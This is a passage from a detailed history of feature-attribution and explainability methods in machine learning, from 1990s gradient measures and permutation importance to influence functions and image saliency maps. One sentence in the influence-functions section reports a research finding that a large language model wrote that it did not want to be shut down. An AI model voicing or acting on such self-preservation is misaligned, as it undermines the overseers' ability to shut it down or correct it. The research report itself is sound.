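A different approach is to measure how strongly the output responds to each feature. This requires no correct answers, because it uses the gradient of the output rather than of the error. Dennis Ruck, Steven Rogers and Matthew Kabrisky published such a measure in 1990. Steppe (1994), in *Feature and Model Selection in Feedforward Neural Networks*, a thesis from the US Air Force Institute of Technology, sets it out as a sum over many sample points:

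saliency of a feature = Σ |gradient of the output for that feature|

For Ana and Ben in the loan network, this gives 3 + 0 = 3 for income and 7 + 1 = 8 for debt. Ruck took absolute values so that positive and negative gradients would not cancel.

The training examples may cover only a small part of the possible inputs, so Ruck added artificial examples. For each training example, he varied one feature at a time across its range while keeping the others fixed. With 20 features and 10 values for each, trying every combination would require 10²⁰ points. With 1,000 training examples, Ruck's method requires 1,000 × 20 × 10 = 200,000 points.

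The idea of using exact derivatives was older. Steppe cites Paul Werbos, who presented a paper on nonlinear sensitivity analysis in 1981. Werbos recommended calculating the derivatives exactly at each data point instead of changing the inputs slightly and recording the result. He also recommended using second derivatives to study how features interact. In 1994, Jacek Zurada and colleagues used the gradients of a network's outputs to decide which inputs to drop. *Determining the Significance of Input Parameters using Sensitivity Analysis* (Engelbrecht, Cloete and Zurada, 1995) continued this work.

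A ranking of features does not show where to stop dropping them, so Lisa Belue and Kenneth Bauer added a feature made of random noise and trained the network many times from different starting weights. They kept only the real features whose average saliency was clearly higher than that of the noise.

Engineers also used gradients to learn about the system that a network modelled. Steppe describes how Guo and Uhrig trained a network to predict a nuclear power plant's heat rate, a measure of its efficiency. They averaged the absolute gradients over the recorded data to find which variables affected the heat rate most. They then trained another network to predict the most influential variable from the rest, to find out what affected that variable. They wanted to help the plant's staff decide which improvements to try first, and did not suggest removing any inputs.

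Gradients can miss features that matter, as they do with Ben's income. When Klimasauskas plotted them for a simple classification problem, they differed noticeably from zero only near the borders between classes.

Outside machine learning, researchers faced the same problem with simulations whose formulas people had written. The Russian mathematician Ilya Sobol' published a solution in 1990, with an English version in 1993. He let all the inputs vary over their full ranges and divided the variance of the output, a measure of its spread, among them. An input's first-order index is the variance of the average output for each value of that input, divided by the total variance:

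Sᵢ = Var(E[output | input i]) / Var(output)

For the weighted sum income − 2 × debt, suppose income and debt vary independently, each with a variance of 1. The score then has a variance of 1 + 4 = 5, so the first-order index is 20 per cent for income and 80 per cent for debt. Another index, the total effect, also counts what an input does in combination with others. If the output is a × b, and a and b are each independently +1 or −1 with equal chance, knowing a alone does not help to predict the output. The first-order index of a is therefore 0, but its total effect is 100 per cent. Sobol' indices are model-agnostic, but in their basic form they assume that the inputs vary independently, which income and debt rarely do.

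### Products of weights

The method that became most popular in ecology needs no data at all. G. David Garson published it in April 1991 in *AI Expert*, a magazine for practitioners. Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, give the formula for a network with one layer of hidden units. If wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output, then:

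importance of input i = Σⱼ |vⱼ| × |wᵢⱼ| / (|w₁ⱼ| + |w₂ⱼ| + …)

The fraction is the input's share of all the weight entering hidden unit j. Garson multiplied this share by the size of the unit's outgoing weight, added the results for all the hidden units, and scaled the totals to sum to 100 per cent.

Because the formula ignores plus and minus signs, it can give credit to an input that has no effect. Consider a network with two inputs and two linear hidden units:

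h1 = 2a + b

h2 = 2a − b

output = h1 − h2 = 2b

The two contributions of input a cancel, so changing a never changes the output. In Garson's method, input a has two-thirds of the weight entering each hidden unit, and both outgoing weights have a size of 1. The totals are therefore 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3 for a and 1/3 + 1/3 = 2/3 for b. The method assigns 67 per cent of the importance to input a and 33 per cent to input b.

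Keeping the signs solves this problem. Multiplying the weights along each path and adding the products gives 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 for a, and 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 for b. Yoon and colleagues used signed products like these, as did the later connection weight approach.

Signed products fail in other networks. Suppose one hidden unit computes max(0, x), another computes max(0, −x), and the output is their sum. The output is then the absolute value of x, so it depends entirely on x. But the signed products, 1 × 1 and −1 × 1, add up to 0. Garson's method correctly gives x some importance in this case.

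Mak and Blanning objected that both methods ignore how strongly each hidden unit responds to its inputs. A hidden unit that hardly responds to anything can still have large weights. Their measure multiplies each signed product by the hidden unit's average slope over the training data. For the loan network, with Ana and Ben as the data, this gives 1.5 for income and −4 for debt, the averages of Ana's and Ben's gradients. It would still give 0 for x in the previous example if positive and negative values of x were equally common.

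Mak and Blanning compared the three measures on a network that predicted whether a company should launch a new product. The network had seven yes/no inputs and was trained on the judgements of 36 business students. All three measures ranked the company's market position first, but Garson's ranked its financial strength second, while the other two ranked the cost of developing the market second. Three methods that did not use a neural network all ranked expected growth in demand first. Mak and Blanning could not tell which ranking was correct, because nobody knew the true importance of each factor.

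### Comparing the measures

Ecologists had the same problem. They used networks to predict, for example, fish density from water depth and the amounts of gravel and mud on the bottom, then ranked these conditions with Garson's method. A 2003 review compared eight methods that ecologists used, but it used field data.

Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, used simulated data instead. They had set the relationships between the variables themselves, so they could compare each method's ranking with the true one. The connection weight approach had an average similarity to the true ranking of 0.92. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and identified either none of the important variables or only the first few. Garson's method, the one ecologists used most often, performed worst.

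Eleven years later, Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, reached the opposite conclusion. He argued that most earlier comparisons had methodological flaws, and in his own simulation Garson's method did better than the connection weight approach in every sample. The two small networks above suggest how both results could be correct. Signed products work well where positive and negative paths cancel, but not where different hidden units handle different ranges of an input, so a simulation with one kind of relationship cannot show which method is better in general. Garson's method is still easy to use. R Documentation's *Variable importance using Garson's algorithm* describes a free version for networks with a single hidden layer and warns that the results do not show the direction of an effect.

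A measure used to choose inputs only has to lead to a good network. In a 2000 conference paper, *Influence of Weight-Decay Training in Input Selection Methods*, Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa tested sixteen measures this way on seven classification problems. They removed the lowest-ranked inputs one at a time, trained at least ten new networks on each remaining set, and looked for the most accurate set with the fewest inputs. On a dataset of credit applications, with six of the measures, a single input was enough to classify 88 per cent of new cases correctly. The best result for any measure was 89.4 per cent, with eight inputs. *A comparative study of feature salience ranking techniques*, from 2001, likewise reports that the plain correlation between an input and the correct answer often works well.

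In Fernández-Redondo and Hernández-Espinosa's overall ranking of sixteen measures, two based on the size of the weights came second and third, and most of the gradient measures came in the middle. The best and the worst both held an input at a fixed value and recorded how much the network's performance fell. Joachim Utans and John Moody had devised the best one to choose economic indicators for predicting the US business cycle. The result can depend heavily on the fixed value. For example, a debt of zero counts in an applicant's favour, so setting debt to zero is not the same as leaving it out. Permutation importance, introduced in 2001, avoids choosing a value by shuffling the feature's actual values among the cases.

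## Which explanation methods came from statistics?

Machine learning took permutation importance, partial dependence plots and influence functions from statistics. Permutation importance and partial dependence plots date from around 2000, when some of the most accurate statistical models were collections of hundreds of decision trees that nobody could read. Influence functions are older and come from research on how much one unusual observation can distort an estimate. Statisticians also found ways to divide a regression's accuracy among its features, but that work is part of the history of the Shapley value.

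### Permutation importance

A random forest is a collection of decision trees that vote. Each tree learns from a random sample of the cases and chooses each question from a random subset of the features. The trees therefore make different mistakes, and their vote is usually more accurate than a single tree. In *Random Forests*, Breiman (2001) set out this method and added a way to find which features a forest depends on, which he considered critical for analyzing medical experiments.

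The random sampling leaves about 37 per cent of the cases out of each tree's training, so every tree comes with its own test cases. Breiman used them as follows:

1. Let each tree vote only on the cases it did not learn from, and count the forest's errors.
2. Shuffle the values of one feature among those cases and leave the other features alone.
3. Run the altered cases through the same trees and count the errors again.
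4. Report the percentage increase in the error rate as the importance of that feature.

Shuffling breaks the link between the feature and the outcome, and the trees need no retraining.

The loan network shows how permutation importance differs from a gradient. If Ana and Ben swap incomes, the network refuses Ana and accepts Ben, so both decisions are wrong. If they swap debts, nothing changes. By this measure, income is important and debt is not, although the gradients in the previous section ranked debt higher. Permutation importance depends on how much a feature varies in the data, and Ana and Ben have the same debt.

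Breiman, who called his approach "only a beginning", tested it on the voting records of 435 members of Congress, using 16 votes to tell Republicans from Democrats. Shuffling one of the votes tripled the error, and a forest that used only that vote did about as well as one that used all 16. In a diabetes dataset, the second feature ranked as by far the most important, followed by the eighth. But adding the eighth to a forest that used only the second lowered the error just from 29.7 to 29.4 per cent, because the two features carried some of the same information.

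The journal received Breiman's manuscript in November 1999 and published it in October 2001. The general idea was older. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, cite several papers from 1997 onwards on adding noise to the inputs of neural networks for the same purpose. But the importance measure spread quickly along with random forests, and within a few years biologists were using it to pick out genetic markers of disease. Molnar and colleagues call it a milestone and counted over 60,000 citations of Breiman's paper by September 2020.

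### Repairs to permutation importance

Biologists often combine features of different kinds, such as a continuous measurement and the amino acid, one of 20, at a given position in a protein. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007), in *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, tested whether a random forest's importance scores are biased toward some kinds of features. They simulated 120 cases with a random yes/no outcome and five features unrelated to it. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. All five should have scored as equally unimportant.

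Gini importance, the other standard measure for random forests, adds up how much splitting the data on each feature improves the separation of the classes. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, where no feature was related to the outcome, it strongly favoured the continuous feature and those with many categories, because they offer more ways to divide the data and so more chances to separate the classes by luck. Permutation importance did better, averaging close to zero for every feature over 1,000 simulations. But it varied most for the feature with 20 categories, so a researcher with only one dataset could easily mistake that feature for an important one. Strobl and colleagues recommended choosing each tree's splits with a fairer statistical test and sampling the data so that no case appears twice. Nembrini, König and Wright later removed the bias from Gini importance as well, in *The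 revival of the Gini importance?* (2018).

*Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) showed that permutation importance can greatly overrate correlated features. In its simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of twelve features plus noise. Features 1 to 4 were highly correlated with one another and had weights of 5, 5, 2 and 0. Features 5 to 8 were independent and had weights of −5, −5, −2 and 0. A measure of each feature's own contribution should rate feature 1 about as highly as feature 5 and give feature 4 no importance, but permutation importance rated the correlated features much too highly.

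This happened partly because a tree often uses feature 4 in place of features 1 and 2 when they are not in its random subset. Shuffling adds to the effect because it breaks the feature's link with the outcome, as intended, but also with the other features, and either break can make the forest less accurate.

Strobl and colleagues therefore shuffled a feature only among cases with similar values of the features correlated with it. For example, they would shuffle the incomes of a bank's applicants only among those with similar debts. They took the groups from the tree, whose questions already divide each feature into ranges. With this conditional importance, features 1 and 5 scored almost the same. Feature 4 still scored too high, but by much less. When they applied both versions to 104 chemical properties of short protein fragments, the polarity at the third position ranked 11th with the original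 version and 7th with the conditional one, moving ahead of two properties whose scores came partly from correlations.

Whether the original measure was wrong depends on what the user wants to know. Suppose a forest uses an applicant's postcode as a stand-in for income. A regulator who asks what the forest relies on should be told about the postcode, but an analyst may want to know what the postcode adds once the income is known, and the correct answer may be nothing. *Conditional variable importance* addresses the analyst's question, and a later letter, *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases*, accepts that the original behaviour is "not outright wrong". Permutation importance can also be too low. *Exploring the variable importance in random forests under correlations* cites Bradley Efron's example from prostate cancer, in which many different combinations of genes could support the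 same prediction, so a forest that lost one gene could rely on others.

Fisher and colleagues detached the measure from forests. Their model-agnostic version, "model reliance", is a ratio:

model reliance = expected error when cases swap values of the feature / expected error on the original data

A value of 2 means that the error doubles without the feature's information, and a value of 1 means that the model does not rely on it.

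Fisher and colleagues also pointed out that one good model may rely on a feature that another doesn't use. If a bank records both salary and monthly pay, one model may use only the salary and another only the pay, with equal accuracy. They therefore considered every model of a given type whose error is within a set margin of a reference model's, and reported the lowest and highest reliance on a feature among them.

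They used this range to study COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, whose formula is secret. Using criminal records from Broward County, Florida, they examined all the models of a flexible type that predicted the COMPAS score well. They concluded that race, sex and stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one of those models relies on these features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody outside the company could check directly.

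### Partial dependence plots

A partial dependence plot can show what happens to a loan score as income rises, whereas permutation importance only ranks features. Jerome Friedman, a statistician at Stanford, needed to show such effects for gradient boosting, which grows small trees one after another, each correcting the errors left by the earlier ones. He announced the preprint of *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 1999) in February 1999, and the *Annals of Statistics* published it in October 2001. An early version already contained the partial dependence plot, so the plot probably dates from 1999.

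To plot the effect of income, the bank sets every applicant's income to $30,000, leaves the other features as they are, runs the model on all these altered applicants and averages the outputs. It then repeats this at $40,000, $50,000 and so on. For a feature value v and N cases:

partial dependence at v = (1/N) × Σᵢ f(v, other features of case i)

In the loan network, with Ana and Ben as the data, the curve for income stays at −1 up to $40,000 and then rises by 3 for every additional $10,000.

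Friedman noted that the plots work for any "black box", including neural networks. He considered averaging only over the applicants who actually earn about $30,000, but rejected this because people with low incomes may also have different debts, and the curve would then mix the effects of income and debt. He recommended the plots for features whose effect does not depend too strongly on the other features.

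A tiny example shows what can go wrong. Let f = x₁ × x₂, and let the data consist of the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The partial dependence at x₁ = v is:

(v × 1 + v × (−1)) / 2 = 0

The plot is flat, as if x₁ had no effect, but the output rises with x₁ at the point with x₂ = 1, where it is v, and falls at the point with x₂ = −1, where it is −v.

Friedman described the partial dependence plot as complete for several forms of function, including products. If f = g(x₁) × h(x₂), the plot for x₁ shows g multiplied by the average of h, so it normally has the same shape as g. But in this example the average of h is zero, so the plot is flat.

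### Individual curves

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues named the individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). An ICE plot has a separate curve for each case, showing how the model's output would change if only the chosen feature changed. Averaging the curves gives the partial dependence plot.

Goldstein and colleagues generated 1,000 cases in which, as x₂ increased, the outcome fell steeply if x₃ was negative and rose just as steeply otherwise. They trained a boosted model on these cases. The model's partial dependence plot for x₂ was nearly flat, but the lines in the ICE plot formed an obvious cross.

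Goldstein and colleagues found a milder version of this in Boston house-price data. On average, a random forest's predictions barely changed with the age of the homes in a neighbourhood. When they started all the curves from the same point, some rose with age and others fell. Greater age went with higher predicted prices in neighbourhoods where homes had more rooms than usual, and with lower prices elsewhere.

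The name "individual conditional expectation plot" dates from 2013, but the idea is older. Friedman had already suggested plotting the curves of a few randomly chosen cases to see how far they departed from the average. Goldstein and colleagues say the method closest to theirs is one that Tony Plate and colleagues published for neural networks in 2000, and Dennis Cook had described similar plots in 1995. Goldstein and colleagues added a general procedure, several variants and free software.

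### Accumulated local effects

Like TREPAN, ICE curves and partial dependence plots can create applicants with unrealistic combinations of income and debt. A flexible model has learned nothing about such applicants, so its outputs for them may be arbitrary, and partial dependence includes those outputs in its average. In *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, Apley (2016) proposed accumulated local effects (ALE) to avoid this problem. The formal publication, co-written with Jingyu Zhu, followed in 2020.

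ALE works with small steps. For the bank, it would:

1. Divide the range of incomes into intervals, such as $30,000 to $40,000.
2. Take only the applicants whose income lies in the interval, and compute each one's score at $40,000 and at $30,000, with debt unchanged.
3. Average the differences.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the highest, and shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

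ALE changes each applicant's income by no more than the width of an interval, so the altered applicants stay close to real ones. Taking differences also avoids the mixing that Friedman objected to. If a model used only debt, every difference in ALE would be zero, whereas a plain average of its predictions for the applicants in each interval would still show an effect of income, because debts differ between the intervals.

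ALE is also faster than partial dependence. With 1,000 applicants, it needs 2,000 runs of the model for 20 intervals, while partial dependence needs 20,000 for 20 incomes.

For f = x₁ × x₂ and the same two points, with intervals from −1 to 0 and from 0 to 1, ALE gives a different result from the other two plots. The point (−1, −1) lies in the lower interval, where the output changes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1. The point (1, 1) lies in the upper interval, where the output changes from 0 to 1, a difference of 1. The curve therefore falls by 1 and then rises by 1, making a V. This is a fair description of the data, because x₂ has the same sign as x₁ at both points. But with a single interval from −1 to 1, the differences are −2 and 2, which average to zero, so the curve is flat again. The result therefore depends on the width of the intervals, and averaging can still hide opposite effects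 within an interval.

Researchers still use ALE. *BRP-GABLE* (2026), for example, divides each continuous feature into 20 intervals to show how it affects a patient's predicted risk over time. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) uses ALE curves to rank features. It argues that the original and conditional importance measures often differ drastically when features are highly correlated, and that both have serious faults, so the problem from 2008 is still unsolved.

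### Influence functions

Influence functions trace a prediction to training examples instead of features. For the bank, these would be the records of past borrowers that led the model to refuse Ben.

Frank Hampel, a Swiss statistician, developed the idea in his doctoral thesis of 1968 and published it in 1974 in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*. He wanted estimates that a few bad observations could not ruin, so he measured how an estimate responds when one value x gets slightly more weight:

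influence of x = (estimate with extra weight ε on x − original estimate) / ε, as ε approaches 0

The influence of a value x on an average is x minus the average, so it has no upper limit. If a clerk types an income of $50,000 as $50 million, the average changes a lot, but the median hardly changes, however large the error.

*Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) introduced a measure of how much each case influences a regression. The measure, now called Cook's distance, adds up the squared changes in all the predictions that result from deleting one case, then divides the total by the number of weights times the mean squared error. In linear regression, a formula gives the exact value for every case without refitting the model.

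Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought the method to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017). They estimated how the loss on a test case, meaning the model's error there, would change if the model had never seen a particular training example z:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) × ∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here n is the number of training examples, and ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z with respect to the model's weights. H is a matrix describing the curvature of the average training loss, with an entry for every pair of weights. Dividing by H converts the gradient on z into a shift in the weights, and ∇L(test) converts that shift into a change in the test loss. The formula estimates the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model, much as *Optimal Brain Damage* did in 1989 for removing weights.

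The weight shift is easy to check for a model that predicts the same income for everyone. If the model is trained on incomes of 3, 4 and 5, with half the squared error as its loss, it predicts the average, 4. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for the third example is 4 − 5 = −1, so the formula estimates that removing this example will shift the prediction by −1/3. The true shift is −1/2, since the average of 3 and 4 is 3.5. With thousands of examples, the two figures would be almost identical.

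For a network with millions of weights, H is too large to store, so Koh and Liang used approximations that compute only its product with a gradient.

In one experiment, Koh and Liang planted an error in a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would return to hospital. The data, from about 20,000 patients, included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the trained model then made wrong predictions for many healthy children. The problem was hard to see in the model's weights, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child. But when Koh and Liang computed how much each training patient influenced the prediction for one of the wrongly classified children, the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as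 any other patient.

### Tracing predictions in large networks

The hospital model was a logistic regression, which has a single best set of weights. A deep network has many, and training may stop before it reaches any of them. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Samyadeep Basu, Phillip Pope and Soheil Feizi compared the estimates with the results of retraining. The estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Their accuracy also varied with the width of the network, the penalty on large weights during training and the test case.

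Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that influence estimates differed from the results of retraining partly because the two measure different things. They found that in deep networks, influence functions approximate how the existing network would change if it had to adjust to the removal of an example while staying close to its current predictions. Retraining from the start may produce a different network. This explanation makes the estimates more meaningful, but it does not help someone who wants to know what the network would have learned without the example.

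Roger Grosse and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, applied influence functions to language models with up to 52 billion weights in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023). They approximated the curvature in separate blocks and searched only part of the training text for each query. In smaller models, the most influential passages often just shared words with the model's output, while in the largest they were more often related to it in meaning. For example, when the model wrote that it did not want to be shut down, its influential passages included a story about a machine's wish to survive. A passage lost nearly all its influence if its key phrases came in the reverse order. Retraining a model of this size without a given passage would take far too much computation, so the accuracy of such estimates has been tested directly only on smaller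 models.

By 2025, the field had a broader name, training-data attribution, and several methods to choose from. Andrew Ilyas and Logan Engstrom's *MAGIC* (2025) computes gradients through every step of a training run and predicts the effect of removing data much more accurately than earlier methods. It requires a training run that can be repeated exactly and a separate long computation for each prediction, which takes a lot of computing power for a large model. On *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark by Cathy Jiao and colleagues, no method was best on every task, and simple baselines were sometimes competitive.

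In the same year, the Allen Institute for AI introduced OLMoTrace, a simpler method that searches trillions of words of training text for exact matches to a model's output. A match shows that the training data contained the phrase, but the model might have written the same phrase without having seen it there.

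## Where did gradient heatmaps come from?

A gradient heatmap colours each pixel of a picture by how strongly a small change in that pixel would affect a model's output. The method dates from December 2009, when a group based mainly in Berlin used gradients to explain individual predictions about handwritten digits and chemicals. In late 2013, three researchers in Oxford applied it to networks that recognise objects in photographs. By the end of 2017, researchers had developed about ten ways to make such a heatmap because they kept finding faults in the existing ones.

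### Gradients for one prediction

The gradient measures of the early 1990s added up gradients over many cases to rank the features of a whole dataset. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, kept the gradient of each case separate. A journal published their paper in 2010. If p(x) is the model's probability that case x belongs to a class, then:

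explanation of case x₀ = gradient of p at x₀

This gives one number per feature. A positive number means a small increase in the feature would raise the probability. If we use the loan network's score instead of a probability, Ana's explanation is 3 for income and −7 for debt, and Ben's is 0 for income and −1 for debt.

Many classifiers output only a label, which has no useful gradient. For these, Baehrens and colleagues built a smooth approximation of the classifier. It estimates the probability of a class at any point from the labels the classifier gives to training cases, with nearer cases counting more. This made the method model-agnostic, although the explanation depends on how closely the approximation matches the classifier.

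They tried this on 16-by-16-pixel scans of digits, using a classifier that distinguished twos from eights. The stand-in's label differed from the classifier's on 2 per cent of the test digits. Displayed as an image, the 256 gradients for a two often showed the strokes that would turn it into an eight. So heatmaps of pixel gradients existed in 2009, but for tiny images and a classifier that was not a neural network.

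Baehrens and colleagues mainly applied their method to drug discovery. They trained a model on 2,000 chemical compounds to predict which ones cause mutations in DNA, using counts of 142 molecular fragments as features, and computed explanations for another 4,512 compounds. Chemists already knew that ten of the fragments cause mutations, and nine of these mostly had positive gradients. When they ranked all 142 fragments by average gradient, the five that chemists knew to be protective had an average rank of 138.

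The separate explanations also revealed an exception that an average over all compounds would have hidden. Epoxides, a group of fragments that usually make a compound mutagenic, had gradients just below zero in nearly all the steroids that contained them. Toxicologists had reported in 1983 that epoxides don't have this effect in steroids.

Baehrens and colleagues also described the method's main weakness, which is that the gradient is zero wherever the probability is at a peak or flat. Second derivatives can still show which feature matters at a peak, though not in which direction, but they don't help where the probability is flat.

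### Saliency maps for photographs

In 2012, a convolutional network by Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues won a contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its error rate was 16.4 per cent, compared with 26.1 per cent for the runner-up. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a grid of activations that shows where its pattern occurs, and later layers apply further filters to these grids. Many such networks use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small patch of a grid.

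Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed gradients for a network of this kind, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For one picture and one class, the saliency of a pixel is:

saliency of pixel = largest of |gradient of the class score| over red, green and blue

If the gradients for a pixel's red, green and blue values are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, its saliency is 0.5. The class score is the network's output for that class before it converts the scores into probabilities. One backward pass through the network, like those used in training to adjust the weights, gives the gradients for every pixel.

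Simonyan and colleagues justified the map by comparison with a weighted sum, in which the size of a pixel's weight shows its importance. Close to any given picture, a network behaves approximately like a weighted sum whose weights are the gradients. They credited Baehrens and colleagues with a similar technique.

The researchers tested the maps by using them to draw boxes around objects, although the training labels contained no locations. Their entry in a 2013 contest got 46.4 per cent of pictures wrong, meaning that none of its five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. The winner, which had learned from labelled locations, got 29.9 per cent wrong. The researchers' result also depended on a separate program that used colour to extend the salient pixels to the rest of the object.

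Mørch and colleagues had already used the name "saliency map" in 1995 for brain images showing how much a network's error over a whole dataset would rise without each input. The 2013 quantity applies to a single picture and does not require the correct label. It is the gradient alone, not multiplied by the size of the input's contribution, so it describes the effect of changing a pixel slightly, not of removing it. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* does not cite the 1995 paper.

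### Deconvolution and occlusion

One month before the Oxford paper, *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) presented two other ways to picture what affects a network. Zeiler and Fergus complained that without understanding why these networks worked, researchers could improve them only by trial and error.

Their first method, the deconvnet, shows which part of a picture produced a chosen activation inside the network. It sets all the other activations in that layer to zero and runs the network backwards, layer by layer:

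1. It undoes max-pooling by returning each value to the position of the largest activation. The network records these positions, or "switches", on the way forward.
2. It replaces negative values with zero.
3. It applies the same filters as the network, flipped vertically and horizontally.

The resulting pictures helped Zeiler and Fergus improve Krizhevsky's network. They saw that its first layer mostly captured very fine and very coarse detail and that its second layer contained artefacts. They made the first filters smaller and moved them across the input image in shorter steps, and the new network classified photographs more accurately.

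Simonyan and colleagues then showed that a deconvnet computes almost the same thing as a gradient. The two differ only at the units that replace negative numbers with zero. The gradient passes back through such a unit only if the unit was active on the forward pass, while the deconvnet passes back any positive signal.

The second method, occlusion, does not use the network's weights. Zeiler and Fergus covered part of the picture with a grey square, ran the network again and repeated this for every position of the square:

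importance of a patch = probability of the class − probability with the patch covered

Covering the dog's face in a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball greatly lowered the probability of "Pomeranian", and the network's most likely answer became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest activation in the top convolutional layer came from the lettering on the car, but the classification depended most on a wheel. A picture of one strong activation can therefore fail to show what the classification depends on.

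Occlusion measures an actual change in the output, so it can work even when the gradient is zero. But it requires running the network once for every position of the square, and the map depends on the square's size and colour. It can also miss evidence that appears twice. If either of two wheels is enough to identify a car, covering one at a time may not change the output.

### Guided backpropagation

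The deconvnet needed the switches from max-pooling, but Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) had built a network without max-pooling in *Striving for Simplicity*. When they applied the deconvnet to its higher layers, the images had no sharp, recognisable structure. Their alternative, guided backpropagation, combines the rules that backpropagation and the deconvnet use for units that replace negative numbers with zero. As *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) explains, it blocks a signal if either the forward or the backward value is negative.

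The table shows what each rule passes back through one unit:

| Input to the unit on the way forward | Signal arriving on the way back | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −1 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation produced much sharper images than the other two rules, with or without switches. Springenberg and colleagues took this as an improvement, but they compared the images by eye. They noted that the result is no longer a true gradient. Blocking every negative signal removes the evidence against a class, which later became a serious problem.

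### Relevance propagation

A gradient shows how to change a score. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues argued that a gradient cannot explain how the existing score came about, because the gradient at a point has no direct relationship to the size of the score there. They wanted to divide the score among the pixels, giving positive shares to evidence for the class and negative shares to evidence against it.

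They considered comparing each picture with a nearby one that has a score of zero. Each pixel's value in the heatmap would be the difference between the two pictures at that pixel, multiplied by the gradient at the zero-score picture. But the nearest such picture can look identical to the original, in which case the heatmap is uninformative.

Their main method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), needs no second picture. It starts with the score at the output and divides it among the units of the layer below, then divides each unit's share in the same way until it reaches the pixels. The total should stay the same from layer to layer. If unit i has activation aᵢ and a connection of weight wᵢⱼ to unit j, the basic rule is:

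relevance from j to i = relevance of j × aᵢwᵢⱼ / (total input to j)

Ana's score of 2 in the loan network shows how this works. Unit A contributes 3 to the score and unit B contributes −1, so these are their relevances. Income contributes 5 to unit A's input and debt contributes −4, for a total of 1. Income therefore receives 3 × 5 / 1 = 15, and debt receives 3 × (−4) / 1 = −12. Debt contributes 2 to unit B's input and the unit's constant contributes −1, again for a total of 1. Debt therefore receives another −1 × 2 / 1 = −2, and the constant receives −1 × (−1) / 1 = 1. The totals are 15 for income, −14 for debt and 1 for the constant, which add up to 2.

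These numbers are also the gradients multiplied by the features, since 3 × 5 = 15 and −7 × 2 = −14. The basic rule always gives this product in networks whose hidden units use max(0, …).

The basic rule also produces huge shares when a unit's positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, because it divides by their sum. Bach and colleagues offered two remedies. One adds a small number ε to the size of the denominator, which limits the shares but loses some of the relevance. The other divides the positive and negative inputs separately:

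relevance from j to i = relevance of j × (α × share of positive input + β × share of negative input), with α + β = 1

With the common choice of α = 2 and β = −1, unit A passes 3 × 2 = 6 to income and 3 × (−1) = −3 to debt, instead of 15 and −12. All these rules divide the same score, so conservation alone does not determine the explanation. Bach and colleagues acknowledged this and described LRP as a set of constraints that different formulas can satisfy.

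They also applied the method to an older type of image classifier that counts small visual patterns. The heatmaps suggested that blue sky helped the classifier to recognise aeroplanes and that it mistook wood and plaster for a cat's fur. In 2016, Sebastian Lapuschkin (formerly Bach) and colleagues used LRP to show that a similar classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright notice that appeared on many of the horse pictures. Heatmaps make errors like this easy to spot, because people can see when a highlighted area is not part of the object.

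### Class activation maps and Grad-CAM

Fine-grained heatmaps often fail to separate one class from another. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows a photograph of a cat and a dog for which guided backpropagation produces nearly the same image whether the chosen class is "cat" or "dog", although a useful explanation of "cat" should highlight the cat.

Class activation maps, from December 2015, can do this for some networks. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, used the fact that the last convolutional layer still records where each pattern occurs. They removed the layers that followed it and instead pooled each grid of activations into a single number, so that a class score was a weighted sum of these numbers. The same weights then give a map:

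map for class c at position (x, y) = Σₖ wₖ × (activation of unit k at that position)

Here wₖ is the weight from unit k to class c. Suppose the layer has two units, each with a two-by-two grid of activations. The fur unit has an activation of 4 in the top left corner and 0 elsewhere, and the grass unit has 2 in each bottom corner and 0 elsewhere. If the weights for "cat" are 1 for fur and −0.5 for grass, the map is 4 in the top left, 0 in the top right and −1 in each bottom corner. The four values add up to the class score of 2.

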